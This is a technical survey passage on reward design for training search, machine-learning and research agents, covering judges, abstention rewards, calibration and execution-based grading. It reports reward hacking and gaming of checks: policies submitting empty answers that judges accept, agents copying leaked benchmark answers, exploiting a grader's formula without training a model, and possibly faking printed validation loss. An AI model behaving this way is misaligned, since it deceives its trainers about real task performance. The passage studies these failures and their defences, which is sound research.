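A judge's agreement with humans on ordinary answers doesn't predict whether it will reject empty ones. Qwen2.5-72B agrees with humans almost as well as GPT-4o does, yet it accepts two thirds of the non-answers. The 97.62% agreement in the Pokee AI study is the same kind of evidence, so it can't rule out this weakness. These judges date from 2025 or earlier, and Zhao, Liu and colleagues didn't test search agents, so the exact rates may not hold for newer judges or for search agents.

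*AdvJudge-Zero* (2025) shows the same drift within a single training run on maths problems. The policy began submitting empty answers at step 169, and the judge approved them. Of the 216 wrong answers the judge accepted over 500 steps, 200 were empty. A hardened judge cut wrongly accepted answers by 94% on average over ten runs.

Master-RM-7B shows that making a judge harder to fool can take little work. Zhao, Liu and colleagues took 160,000 graded answers, added 20,000 opening sentences from model-generated solutions, labelled as wrong, and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on the combined data. Hiding the question from the judge also helped a great deal in maths, cutting Qwen2.5-72B's acceptance of non-answers from 87.6% to zero on one benchmark. On a set of general reasoning questions, where the judge often needs the question to make sense of the answer, the rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%. Asking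 the judge to reason before giving its verdict did not reliably help and sometimes made the results much worse.

For short factual answers, a program can handle part of the defence by giving zero to any answer that contains no letters or digits before it reaches the judge. Wan and colleagues' prompt has a rule against empty answers for the same purpose, but that rule works only if the judge follows it.

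### Answer keys on the open web

Even a perfect judge with a perfect reference can reward the wrong behaviour, because it grades only the final answer. An agent searching the live web may find a page that contains both the question and its answer, and copying that answer earns the same reward as working it out.

Anthropic found this in tests of its own models on BrowseComp, a benchmark of 1,266 questions that require persistent web searching. According to the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, an improved detection method flagged 11 "unintended solutions" in a run where several copies of the model worked together. Anthropic blocked the leaks and ran those questions again. The model still got eight right, and its score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%. Anthropic also flagged 11 solutions from the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6, but only five answers stayed correct, and the score fell from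 82.62% to 82.07%.

Older benchmarks leak far more. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) followed an open agent, Tongyi DeepResearch, through six medical benchmarks. On MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions, the agent came across the published answer for nearly a quarter of the questions. Its provisional answer was right 19% of the time in the turn before it saw the published one (counting no answer as wrong) and 79% of the time in the turn after. Gemini Deep Research visited pages with both question and answer for 60 of 100 questions from another medical exam, but it scored 97% without web search and 99% with it, so it had little need for those pages.

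All of this concerns testing, where a leak inflates a score. In training, the reward would also teach the agent to look for leaks. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), the report on a model from Xiaomi, gives the clearest warning. It describes coding agents that pass tests by fetching existing solutions over the network, and training can reinforce this habit. The developers removed leaked solutions, restricted access and told the model not to look for them. They also had another agent search for remaining shortcuts, and it found many.

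Leakage is harder to define for research agents, since their job is usually to find a page that states the answer. Wang and colleagues found no leaked answers when they gave medical exam questions to Valyu, a commercial agent that appears to search curated sources. They put its leakage rate at 78% on questions built from abstracts in PubMed, a database of medical papers. Opening the paper that a question is based on is arguably good research, unlike copying from a page that exists only because somebody published the benchmark.

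Trainers can block known sites and review transcripts, as Anthropic does when it tests models on Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-level questions. They can also write new questions and keep them private. Searching a frozen collection of pages gives them the most control, but it may lower performance. In the comparison by Wan and colleagues, the three agents trained on static or simulated search results scored between 19% and 51%, while those trained on the live web all scored above 56%. Those agents also differ in their training data and methods, so the gap only roughly indicates how much a frozen collection would lower scores.

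## Rewarding "I don't know": binary, three-valued and continuous scores for factual answers

Under every reward described so far, an honest "I don't know" scores no higher than a wrong answer. With exact match or any other 0/1 reward, an agent with probability *p* of being right gets an average reward of *p* by answering and 0 by abstaining, so it does better to guess. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) makes the same point about benchmarks, whose binary grading rewards guessing and bluffing.

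Search agents do learn to guess. In *BAPO*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested a 7B model on 80 questions before and after training it on correctness alone, with instructions to write "I don't know" when it couldn't solve a question. Training raised accuracy from 41% to 51% and cut the share of "I don't know" responses from 19% to 4%. When the model did answer, it was hardly more reliable, getting 51% right before training and 53% after. In *EchoSpec*, the released Search-R1 7B model also abstains less often than its base model, by 5 to 15 percentage points on all seven datasets.

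A penalty for wrong answers changes the sum. With +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −*c* for a wrong one, answering earns *p* − *c*(1 − *p*) on average, which is positive only if

**p > c / (1 + c)**

The threshold is 50% for *c* = 1, 80% for *c* = 4 and 90% for *c* = 9. Trainers can get the same thresholds by giving 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and *r* for abstaining, because answering then has the higher expected reward only if *p* exceeds *r*. Adding a constant to every reward or multiplying them all by a positive constant doesn't change the advantages in GRPO, so rewards of 1, 0 and −1 for right, abstaining and wrong give the same advantages as 1, 0.5 and 0.

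### A middle score for abstaining

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested the *c* = 1 version with GRPO in *TruthRL*. In a group with one right answer, one "I don't know" and six wrong answers, a binary reward gives the abstention the same advantage as the wrong answers, −0.38. The three-valued reward gives the right answer an advantage of +2.33, the abstention +0.90 and each wrong answer −0.54. The abstention's advantage is positive whenever wrong answers outnumber right ones in the group, which is the same one-half threshold as before.

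They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B on CRAG, a benchmark of factual questions, and tested them on CRAG, Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MuSiQue. These are Llama's averages when it had retrieved documents to read:

| Training | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (prompt only) | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
| Imitation of reference answers | 41.1% | 58.9% | 0% |
| Reinforcement learning, binary reward | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
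| Reinforcement learning, three-valued reward | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |

Compared with the binary reward, the three-valued reward reduced right answers by about 8 points and wrong answers by 29 points. The model declined questions that the binary-trained model got right roughly one time in five, so declining was sensible at a threshold of one half. Right answers fell further on the multi-step questions of MuSiQue, from 26.1% to 15.0%, though wrong answers fell from 73.7% to 15.9%. For Qwen, right answers fell by about 10 points on average.

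Wei and colleagues also tried scores of −0.5 and +0.5 for abstaining, which move the threshold to 25% and 75%. With scores of −0.5, 0 and +0.5, the model abstained on 15%, 24% and 34% of CRAG questions and gave wrong answers to 27%, 19% and 16%. They conclude that 0 is best because it gives the largest surplus of right answers over wrong ones. But that measure weights the three outcomes the same way as the reward with a score of 0, so that reward was likely to do best on it. If a wrong answer does three times as much harm as a right one does good, +0.5 scores best on the same figures.

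### Why a stiffer penalty can fail

A 90% threshold might seem wiser for medical or legal questions, and a penalty of *c* = 9 should produce it. But Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, show that GRPO can erase the effect of the penalty's size. Suppose seven of eight rollouts abstain and one answers, earning +1 if it is right and −9 if it is wrong. Dividing by the standard deviation turns these rewards into advantages of +2.65 and −2.65. Training then favours answering whenever the agent is right more than half the time, whatever the penalty. RLOO keeps the penalty at its intended size.

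The other problem is that learning to decline hard questions can also make a model decline easy ones, because the same model answers both. Che and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on a mixture of questions where always answering loses points on average. Within ten training steps, its median probability of answering 500 easier questions fell from 1.000 to below 0.01 in all three runs. The model still knew most of the answers, getting 94% to 97% right when forced to answer. The collapse didn't happen when they removed the reward signal from the hard questions only. A single run with a 7B model also collapsed, and recovered only after more than 6,000 steps. They used RLOO here, so GRPO's division can't have caused the collapse.

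This failure differs from the drift into giving no answer under exact match or F1, because here the reward itself favours declining on many questions. It can also happen at *c* = 1. *KARL* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B abstained too much early in training on Natural Questions and never recovered.

TruthRL's Llama model, with documents, may have kept answering because it started with slightly more right answers than wrong ones on CRAG, which made the average reward for answering positive. That can't be the whole reason, because Qwen without documents started with 31% right and 48% wrong and still ended up answering about a third of the questions.

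### Zero for a single contradiction

A three-valued reward needs a reference answer, which a long response doesn't have. Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, check the response against web pages instead. They store up to ten pages for each training question, pick the eight passages most relevant to the response, and have Qwen3-32B look for contradictions. Their "binary retrieval-augmented reward" is 1 if the judge finds none and 0 if it finds any.

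The main rival was VeriScore, a continuous score that splits the response into claims and measures the share that the pages support. Another judge rated overall quality from 0 to 10. Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with each reward, using questions that people had really asked a chatbot:

| Training reward | False claims in long answers | Wrong short answers | AlpacaEval (general answer quality) |
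|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 |
| Quality rating, 0 to 10 | 65.4% | 58.4% | 55.0 |
| VeriScore | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 |
| Binary contradiction check | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 |

A model can raise its VeriScore by adding true but irrelevant statements, or by keeping to generalities that nobody could dispute. Under the binary check, neither tactic helps a response that contains an error. VeriScore training did less damage to general quality on Qwen3-4B, where it lowered AlpacaEval from 41.7 to 38.4.

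The rewards in the table differ in both scale and the question put to the judge (supported, or not contradicted). Two further tests help separate their effects. Turning VeriScore into a yes/no score with a cut-off at 0.5 still hurt general quality, so a binary scale isn't enough by itself. Asking the contradiction judge for a rating from 0 to 10 also worked badly, because the policy exploited the judge's bias toward certain styles. The benefit seems to need both the binary scale and a check of the response as a whole.

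Long answers lost little useful detail. In biographies, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6. On short questions, the model abstained much more often than before, on 55% of PopQA (questions about obscure facts) and 28% of GPQA (graduate-level science). It lost less than 15% of its right answers by abstaining, and when forced to answer, it did as well as before.

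That restraint comes from the penalty for drifting away from the original model, which already answers most questions. The reward alone wouldn't produce it, because "I don't know" contradicts nothing and so earns 1, the same as a right answer. The threshold is therefore 100%, and a policy that followed only the reward would never risk an answer. With a weaker penalty, the policy wrote short, uninformative responses. Chen and colleagues also stopped training if any general benchmark fell by more than 10%.

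This design would work less well for research reports, which contain many claims. If each claim has a 95% chance of passing the check, independently of the others, a response with 14 claims passes about half the time, but a report with 100 claims passes about 0.6% of the time. Nearly every group of eight reports would then score all zeros and provide no training signal. The check also misses invented claims about things the stored pages don't mention.

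### A penalty on the stated confidence

Instead of forcing a choice between answering and declining, trainers can have the model always answer and say how sure it is. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, use this reward, where *q* is the stated confidence between 0 and 1, and "correct" is 1 or 0:

**reward = correct − (q − correct)²**

The squared term is the Brier score, a standard measure in weather forecasting. A right answer costs the model (1 − *q*)² and a wrong one costs it *q*², so the expected penalty is

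p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

Subtracting this from *p*, the expected score for correctness, leaves

**expected reward = p² − (q − p)²**

The second part is zero only when *q* = *p*, so the model earns the most by stating its true chance of being right. An answer with a 60% chance of being right earns 0.36 on average if the model states 60% confidence, but only 0.20 if it states 100%. The first part grows with *p*, so the model should also choose the answer most likely to be right. Without the separate point for correctness, a model that stated its true confidence would average −*p*(1 − *p*), and a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence would earn the maximum.

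Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA questions. They removed none, one or both of the paragraphs that hold the answer, and supplied eight paragraphs with each question. Accuracy was 62.1% with their reward and 63.0% with a plain 0/1 reward, but the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy fell from 0.37 to 0.03. The 0/1 model's gap equals its error rate, which means its stated confidence was almost always close to 100%. On six other datasets, their reward reduced the gap from 0.46 to 0.21, which still leaves the model badly overconfident.

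A model can be well calibrated on average without reliably giving its wrong answers lower confidence. The model was more confident in a right answer than in a wrong one 69% of the time, where chance is 50%. A second 7B model, trained only to predict whether the first model's answers were right, did almost as well on HotpotQA but worse on the other datasets. Reasoning about uncertainty also lengthened the output from 92 tokens to 249.

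If a model states its confidence instead of saying "I don't know", the people using it can choose the threshold for showing an answer without retraining it. A hospital could hide answers below 90% confidence, and a trivia app could show everything. Che and colleagues distrust abstention rewards because a model can collapse into declining to answer, so they recommend having it always answer and give its confidence. They add that the point for correctness should weigh more than the confidence penalty. With equal weights, the best expected reward is *p*², where *p* is the chance of a correct answer, so raising *p* from 0 to 0.1 on a hard question adds only 0.01.

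The model also has to try different confidence values to learn which ones score better, as *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out. If the model states 95% in all eight rollouts, the group contains no evidence that 40% would have scored better.

### From supplied documents to search agents

None of these three main studies trained a model to search. The TruthRL and HotpotQA models were given their documents, and in the work of Chen and colleagues only the judge had pages to consult. Unlike these models, a search agent may raise its chance of being right by searching again. Declining after one search is less work than finding the answer on the tenth, so a reward for "I don't know" can discourage the searching that the trainers want.

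*To Answer or to Abstain* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) reports that a reward of just 0.05 for declining led an agent with no prior imitation training to refuse 99.9% of questions. The agent started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, searched the 2018 Wikipedia snapshot and had up to 20 turns. By the threshold formula, it should have declined only when its chance of being correct was below 5%. The cause is probably GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation, as with the formatting bonus in the earlier example. In a group of 16 with 15 wrong answers, a lone refusal gets an advantage of +3.87 whether the reward for declining is 0.05 or 0.5.

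Imitation of 5,000 successful rollouts from a stronger model prevented the collapse. Zhang and colleagues then compared fixed rewards with one that depends on how often an earlier version of the agent solved the same question:

| Reward for "I don't know" | Right, all questions | Declined | Right, when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55.2% | 1.2% | 55.9% |
| 0.2 | 48.8% | 23.9% | 64.9% |
| 0.4 | 46.9% | 33.8% | 70.8% |
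| Set for each question | 52.9% | 19.2% | 66.2% |

In the last row, the reward for declining a question starts at about 0.45 if the earlier agent solved it 5% of the time, and at about 0.13 if that agent solved it half the time. Training lowers these rewards when the agent declines more often than expected and raises them when it declines less often. The result beats a fixed reward of 0.2 in every respect, although it is the best of five settings. *TIAR* (2026) also replaces the fixed threshold of one half with one that depends on difficulty.

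Liu and colleagues give their agent, which is limited to three searches, a reward of 0.5 for "I don't know" only if no rollout in the group found the right answer. For most of early training, "I don't know" earns nothing. With a 7B model, accuracy over four benchmarks fell from about 51.7% to 50.5%, while accuracy on the questions it answered rose to 57.8%. Giving a 3B agent a fixed 0.5 for "I don't know" made it decline 53% of questions and cut its accuracy from 45% to 31%. Of the questions declined by the agent trained with the full method, an agent trained only for correctness could solve about a quarter at least once in five tries.

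Researchers have also applied the confidence approach to search agents. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) measured a 3B model's confidence in its wrong answers on HotpotQA. It averaged 0.86 when the model answered from memory, 0.91 with a search tool and 0.97 after Search-R1 training. Running code had the opposite effect on maths problems, presumably because a failed program is harder to ignore than a slightly off-topic page.

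They then trained Search-R1 agents with several confidence rewards. Damani and colleagues' reward gives 0 to any answer with zero confidence, whether right or wrong. Xuan and colleagues' version gives a right answer at least 1 and a wrong one at most 0. It cut the calibration gap by up to 68% with competitive accuracy, and the gain carried over from the local Wikipedia copy to live web search. *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) suggests that the Brier term isn't essential. Once training included rewards calculated across several questions, removing the term made little difference or even helped.

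All of these search agents give short answers, mostly to questions that can be answered from Wikipedia, and the longest rollouts run to 20 turns. An agent that reads for 100 turns and writes a report would need to be sure of some claims and doubtful about others, and a single confidence figure at the end can't show which claims are which.

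## Running the code: machine-learning agents trained on Kaggle tasks

When an agent's output is a program, the reward can come from running it. Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions, has many suitable tasks. Competitors get training data and a test set without labels. Their programs learn from the training data and predict the missing labels, and a grader scores the predictions. OpenAI's benchmark MLE-bench packages 75 past competitions with graders.

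Yang, He-Yueya and Liang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, used these test scores as the reward. Their agent, the small model Qwen2.5-3B, reads a task description and writes a short plan and one program. In about half of its attempts, it revises an earlier program. The researchers trained the model with PPO separately for each task, which took one to three days on eight GPUs. They ran into three problems.

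### Fast programs crowd out better ones

One task is to predict whether an online request for a free pizza succeeded. A logistic regression, a simple statistical model, runs in under a second, while a better program from later in training took 115 seconds. The trainers run many programs at once and update the policy as results arrive, so fast programs can supply more of the results.

Suppose the policy writes a certain program with probability π, the program runs for Δt seconds, and its average advantage is A. According to Yang and colleagues, it returns about πT/Δt results in a training period of length T, so its total push on the policy is proportional to

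**(π × T / Δt) × A**

Their remedy multiplies each update by Δt, which cancels the division and leaves π × T × A. (In practice they also divide by the batch's average running time, to avoid very large updates.)

For example, suppose two programs are equally likely and results are collected for 1,000 seconds. The fast program runs for 5 seconds and has an advantage of 0.2, and the slow one runs for 100 seconds and has an advantage of 1. The fast program returns 100 results, whose advantages add up to 20, and the slow one returns 5 results, whose advantages add up to 5. Weighting each result by its running time changes these totals to 100 and 500, so the better program now has the larger effect on training.

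The derivation assumes that π determines how much *time* goes to each program. If every worker instead drew a program, ran it to the end and drew another, results would arrive in proportion to π whatever the running times, so no correction would be needed. The bias towards fast programs comes from the training loop, which starts more programs than it needs and updates on the first 128 to finish. Slow programs also time out more often. Weighting by running time therefore counteracts the bias, but not exactly, and it can't help programs that time out.

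Without the weighting, the agent settled on logistic regression for the pizza task and scored 0.64, where random guessing scores 0.5. With the weighting, it found gradient boosting, which is slower but stronger. The average running time still fell during training.

A year later, in *Reward-rate Policy Gradient for Efficient Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, Tian and Yang (2026) deliberately penalized running time. Their reward is the score minus a penalty for each second, which they estimate from the agent's past results. On its own, this reward would teach the agent to write programs that crash. With a penalty of 0.01 per second, a program that scores 0.8 after 100 seconds gets a reward of −0.2, while one that fails after a tenth of a second gets −0.001. They therefore penalize every failure as if it had run for the full time limit, usually 600 seconds, and subtract another 10, which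 lowers the reward for the crash in this example to −16.

On 22 MLE-bench tasks, their 4B agent scored on average 19.2% better within a fixed time budget than one trained on the score alone. This average leaves out the tasks with the largest and smallest gains. In a task to identify who wrote horror stories, their agent wrote a program that ran in 5 seconds with an error of 0.469, while the other agent's program took 13 seconds and had an error of 0.727.

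### Credit for programs that almost work

A program that fails while saving its predictions also gets the same test score as one that fails on its first line. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey by Masud, Wasi and colleagues, identifies sparse pass/fail feedback as a recurring problem. They recommend keeping execution as the main reward wherever code can be tested, and adding other signals only to fill the gaps.

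Yang and colleagues give failed programs partial credit for progress messages. A second copy of Qwen2.5-3B inserts up to seven print statements into the agent's program, such as "loaded data" and "trained model", each placed after the step it describes. A program that fails completely gets −10, and each message that appears in the output adds 0.1. A program that prints all seven messages but fails to save its predictions gets −9.3. A valid submission gets its test score, generally between −1 and 1.

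In the three plotted tasks, average scores rose faster with the messages than without them. On a plant-disease task, one training run without messages never produced a valid program.

The copy that inserts the messages is frozen, so training never changes it. If the policy inserted its own messages, it could earn credit by printing "trained model" without training anything. Freezing the copy doesn't fully prevent this, because the policy still writes the program and can include the same print statements. It can learn the wording from the prompts for revising a program, which show the earlier program's output. The possible gain is small, though, as seven fake messages add only 0.7 to a failed program's reward. Secret wording that changes with every run would remove the incentive.

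As a side effect, the large penalty for failure favours simple, safe programs. Raising the score on the pizza task from 0.64 to 0.66 adds 0.02 to the reward, while a failure lowers it by about 10. The better program is therefore worth attempting only if it increases the chance of failure by less than about 0.2 percentage points. This preference for simple programs may partly explain why running times kept falling.

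### Skipping the machine learning

In another task, the agent has to pick out the phrase in a tweet that carries its sentiment. The grader uses Jaccard similarity, which is the number of words two phrases share divided by the number of distinct words across the two. At one stage of the research, the agent stopped training models for this task and instead wrote a program that used the Jaccard formula to search the test tweets for the best phrase.

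The program never touched the grader or the hidden labels, so this isn't tampering. But the agent was prompted to train a model, and the reward was given without checking whether it had. Yang and colleagues blame the sparse reward, because loading the training data correctly is hard for a small model, and a program that ignores the data fails less often.

Partial credit makes it easier for the agent to learn to write a real training program, but it doesn't penalise the shortcut, because a valid submission earns its test score however the program produced it. The agent's final score on this task was 0.596, higher than that of any model in the comparison, though that doesn't show whether the agent had gone back to using machine learning.

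### What the 2025 results can show

Yang and colleagues compared their agent, a trained 3B model, with larger models that used AIDE, a program that has a model write and refine many solutions and keeps the best one. They report that the 3B model was best on 8 of 12 tasks, although their results table shows it was best on 7. On average, it did 22% better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 24% better than GPT-4o.

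Those models are long out of date, and the average depends heavily on how the tasks are scored. In the results table, the average gain over Claude is about 48% on the four tasks that measure error, where halving a small error counts as a 50% gain. On the other seven tasks for which Claude had a score, the average gain is about 10%.

The comparison also favours the trained model in three ways. Yang and colleagues chose the 12 tasks because the untrained Qwen model could already produce at least one valid solution in 128 attempts. Reinforcement learning needs some successes to learn from, so the choice made sense for training, but the results don't show how the trained model would perform on the other 63 tasks.

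They also report the best of 128 final programs, as scored by the test-set grader. If all 128 were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, the best would still be about 2.6 standard deviations above the average. AIDE also keeps its best solution, but agents on MLE-bench normally have to choose it using their own validation data, without seeing test scores.

Finally, the test score was also the training reward, so the hidden labels influenced every update, and the model was tested on the task it had trained on. The experiment shows that reinforcement learning can find good programs for a particular competition, but not that the model became better at machine learning in general. Tian and Yang also train and test on the same tasks.

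### Testing on new competitions

Several studies from 2026 train agents on one set of tasks and test them on another. The studies usually test on MLE-Bench Lite, a set of 22 competitions, and measure the share of tasks on which the agent would have won a medal.

Training one model on many competitions requires a common scale, because an error of 0.4 in one task can't be compared with an accuracy of 0.9 in another. Cai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AceGRPO*, use *s*, the share of human competitors that the program outranks. An invalid program earns 0, and a valid one earns

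**reward = (1 − α) × s + α × max(0, (s − previous s) / (1 − previous s))**

where α sets the weight of improvement over the previous program. Moving from 0.80 to 0.90 closes half of the remaining gap, so the improvement term is 0.5.

Training on 134 competitions, after those that overlap with MLE-bench were removed, raised a 30B model's medal rate from 27.3% to 51.5%. Plain GRPO reached only 34.9% with the same number of training steps, so much of the improvement came from the method of choosing practice problems. This method saves the agent's unfinished programs as new starting points and favours those from which attempts get different scores, which leaves fewer groups of attempts without a training signal.

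Two other studies use medal thresholds as the scale. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, score the final result of a rollout, while Du, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *MLExpert*, score every experiment within it:

| Result | Reward in Zhou and colleagues | Reward in Du and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Program error | 0 | −1.0 |
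| No submission that can be scored | 0 | −0.6 |
| Valid, below the human median | 0.3 | −0.4 |
| Above the median, no medal | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| Bronze | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Silver | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Gold | 0.9 | 2.0 |

Zhou and colleagues give a bonus of up to 0.1 for correct format. Du and colleagues add 0.2 if a valid submission beats the previous one and subtract 0.2 if it is worse.

Zhou and colleagues also cut the average running time of programs from 196 seconds to 14 by generating 848 artificial tasks with only 50 to 200 data samples each. Training with the rewards in the table raised their 30B model's medal rate on the test tasks from 13.6% to 27.3%, or from three tasks to six. The rate stayed at 13.6% when the reward counted only format and gold medals. For the 14B model, the difference between the two rewards was a single task. A gold-only reward is also about the weakest alternative they could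 have chosen. When the 30B model worked inside AIDE, training did not raise its medal rate above 13.6%.

Du and colleagues report the highest medal rate of these studies. Their 35B model rose from 37.9% to 72.7%, level with much larger models such as Kimi-K3. Most of the rise came from imitating stronger models' work, which brought the model to 62.1%. Reinforcement learning with a reward for each experiment then added the remaining 10.6 points, while GRPO with one reward per run lowered the rate from 62.1% to 56.1%. The difference between the two kinds of reinforcement learning is between three and four of the 22 tasks. *Sage-A1.5* (2026) describes another model trained with rewards for each experiment.

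Du and colleagues use the reward directly as the advantage, which GRPO does not do, so training makes any experiment with a negative reward less likely. This includes an experiment that improves on the last one but still misses a medal, which gets −0.2. An agent that already has a gold-level program gets 2.0 for another experiment that changes nothing. The reward for improvement still seems to help, since the medal rate was lower without it, at 66.7%.

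### Tampering with the grader

An execution reward is only as reliable as its grader. Du and colleagues had AI agents convert 160 old competitions into training tasks, and human reviewers then rejected six because the labels or scoring code had problems. An agent may also interfere with a grader that works correctly.

Agents that repair software earn a reward when the repaired program passes its tests, and some pass without working out the repair. In *LEGO-RL*, Du, Jiang and colleagues (2026) observed agents taking shortcuts that exposed grading information, and faults in the test environments that made the reward independent of the agent's actions.

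Even rare cheating can spread quickly on hard tasks. If every honest attempt in a group fails and one attempt copies a published fix, GRPO strongly reinforces the copying.

The LEGO-RL defences mostly remove opportunities to cheat. While the agent works, the system hides the project's version history, which can contain the fix. The system restores the history if the tests need it. A separate process that the agent can't modify controls network access. The task includes the other software the tests need, so grading doesn't depend on the internet. Trainers can also run the tests from a clean copy, so that changes the agent made to the test files have no effect.

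Some leaks come from how trainers prepare the tasks. *MiMo-V2.6* warns that building a project with the correct fix already applied can leave files that reveal the fix. Its developers also added examples to an earlier training stage to counter the model's tendency to exploit rewards, and found that these improved its behaviour.

In a second experiment, Tian and Yang's agent proposes changes to a script that trains a small language model. The reward depends on the validation loss that the script prints, so the agent could cheat by making it print a false number. Their program rejects any change to the lines that report the loss, and an LLM judge votes three times on whether the new script breaks the rules. A script that alters the validation data or the reporting schedule counts as a failure. The score still comes from running the code, but preventing cheating now depends partly on a judge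 that the agent might learn to fool.

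## Research ideas scored by experiment, and research plans scored by checklist

Unlike a Kaggle agent, which writes the program that is scored, a model that proposes research writes only a description of what to try. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) had software build and test every idea and used the measured result as the reward. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) had a judge grade the proposals against a checklist without running them.

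### An experiment for every idea

Si and colleagues chose two problems from language-model research. In the pre-training problem, the model suggests changes to nanoGPT, a public program that trains a small language model from scratch. The changed program trains a 124-million-parameter model for 25 minutes, and the reward is 1 divided by that model's loss (its prediction error on held-out text). In the post-training problem, the model suggests changes to a program that uses GRPO to make a 1.5-billion-parameter model better at mathematics, and the reward is that model's highest accuracy on validation problems within a fixed time. The suggested changes can range from a new learning rate to a new architecture.

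Qwen3-30B proposes the ideas. An automated executor passes each idea, without the reasoning behind it, to another language model, which drafts ten versions of the code change. That model can revise a version up to twice if it doesn't fit the existing program. The executor runs the first version that fits, and an idea whose code crashes gets a reward of 0.

During development, some changes to nanoGPT let the trained model see the tokens it was supposed to predict, which made the loss misleadingly low. Si and colleagues therefore wrote a final test in which the model predicts one token at a time, and they froze the test's settings. For the maths problem, they kept the validation code in a separate file that the executor can't open or edit. These measures block tampering, but they don't show whether a winning idea would also work on other data or in a larger model, which Si and colleagues list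 as a limitation.

Training used GRPO with one prompt per problem. Each update compared a very large group of ideas, 128 for pre-training or 256 for maths. Testing a pre-training idea takes eight GPUs and testing a maths idea takes one, so running a whole group at once takes 1,024 GPUs for pre-training or 256 for maths.

### Better on average, no better at best

The average reward rose on both problems, from 0.253 to 0.343 after 40 epochs in maths and from 0.194 to 0.246 after 68 epochs in pre-training. But the reward of the best idea in each epoch fluctuated without a clear upward trend. This is a poor result for research, where one breakthrough is worth more than many safe ideas.

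Both averages are below the score of the unchanged program, which is 0.480 in maths and 0.307 (1/3.255) in pre-training. Failed ideas pull the averages down. If every pre-training idea that ran had only matched the unchanged program, an average of 0.194 would mean that 63% of ideas ran, and 0.246 would mean that 80% did. The whole improvement could therefore have come from proposing ideas that are easier to code.

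In pre-training, the policy converged on two simple changes, replacing a standard normalisation layer with another and averaging the model's weights over several checkpoints. Together they made up 51 of 128 ideas at the start and 119 of 128 at the end. The policy's reasoning also became much shorter. In the first 20 epochs, ideas that followed the longest reasoning ran less often than those that followed the shortest. Si and colleagues suggest that long reasoning leads to complicated ideas, which the executor often fails to build, so training favours shorter reasoning.

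As in the Kaggle experiments, the penalty for failure favours caution. The best pre-training idea in the study, which came from a different model, reached a loss of 3.141. That earns a reward of 0.318, only 0.011 more than changing nothing, so it beats a safe idea on average only if it fails less than about 3.5% of the time.

Even when such an idea works, GRPO gives it barely more advantage than an ordinary one. Suppose a group of 128 contains 47 failures, 80 ideas that match the unchanged program and one that reaches 3.141. Each failure gets an advantage of −1.31, each ordinary idea gets +0.76, and the breakthrough gets +0.84.

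Si and colleagues tried three remedies on the maths problem and stopped each one early. Showing the policy earlier ideas and their results made no significant difference. A length bonus stopped the reasoning from shrinking but didn't raise the total reward. A penalty for reusing words from the previous epoch's ideas kept the wording varied but didn't markedly improve the rewards.

Varied wording may be the wrong target. *REI* (Zou, Feng and colleagues, 2026) trained an idea generator with a verifier, a model that has learned from the history of software projects to predict whether a change will help, and grouped the ideas by method. Under GRPO, the policy was describing the same few methods in different words. Measures of varied wording changed by 2% to 8%, while measures of varied methods changed by 18% to 29%.

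A more accurate verifier made this worse. The most common family supplied 49.1% of ideas with the weakest of three verifiers and 62.5% with the strongest. Zou and colleagues explain that an accurate verifier preserves the ranking of the families more faithfully, so the favoured family wins more consistently. GRPO raised the verifier's score for the best of eight ideas on the training task, but that gain largely disappeared on other tasks.

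Their result bears on a disagreement about what to fix. *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (2026) uses the experiment of Si and colleagues as a test question, asking language models to choose the next research step. The expected answer is a better executor that can implement complex ideas. Claude Opus 4.5 chose a better learning objective instead, which is wrong according to the answer key. A better executor would surely help, but it probably wouldn't be enough, because the policy in *REI* narrowed even though the verifier scores ideas without running them, so no idea loses points because of a crash.

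### Searching with the same executor

Si and colleagues also used the executor for evolutionary search, which doesn't change the model's weights. In each round, the model sees earlier ideas and their results, then writes new ones. Some combine earlier ideas that beat the unchanged program, and others are meant to differ from everything tried so far. Combinations start as half of the new ideas, and their share grows over time.

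Within ten rounds, the search found a maths recipe that reached 69.4% accuracy, compared with 48.0% for the unchanged program. The best student in a Stanford course with the same assignment had reached 68.8%. In pre-training, the search cut the time needed to reach a target loss from 35.9 minutes to 19.7, although the best human entry on the public leaderboard needs 2.1 minutes.

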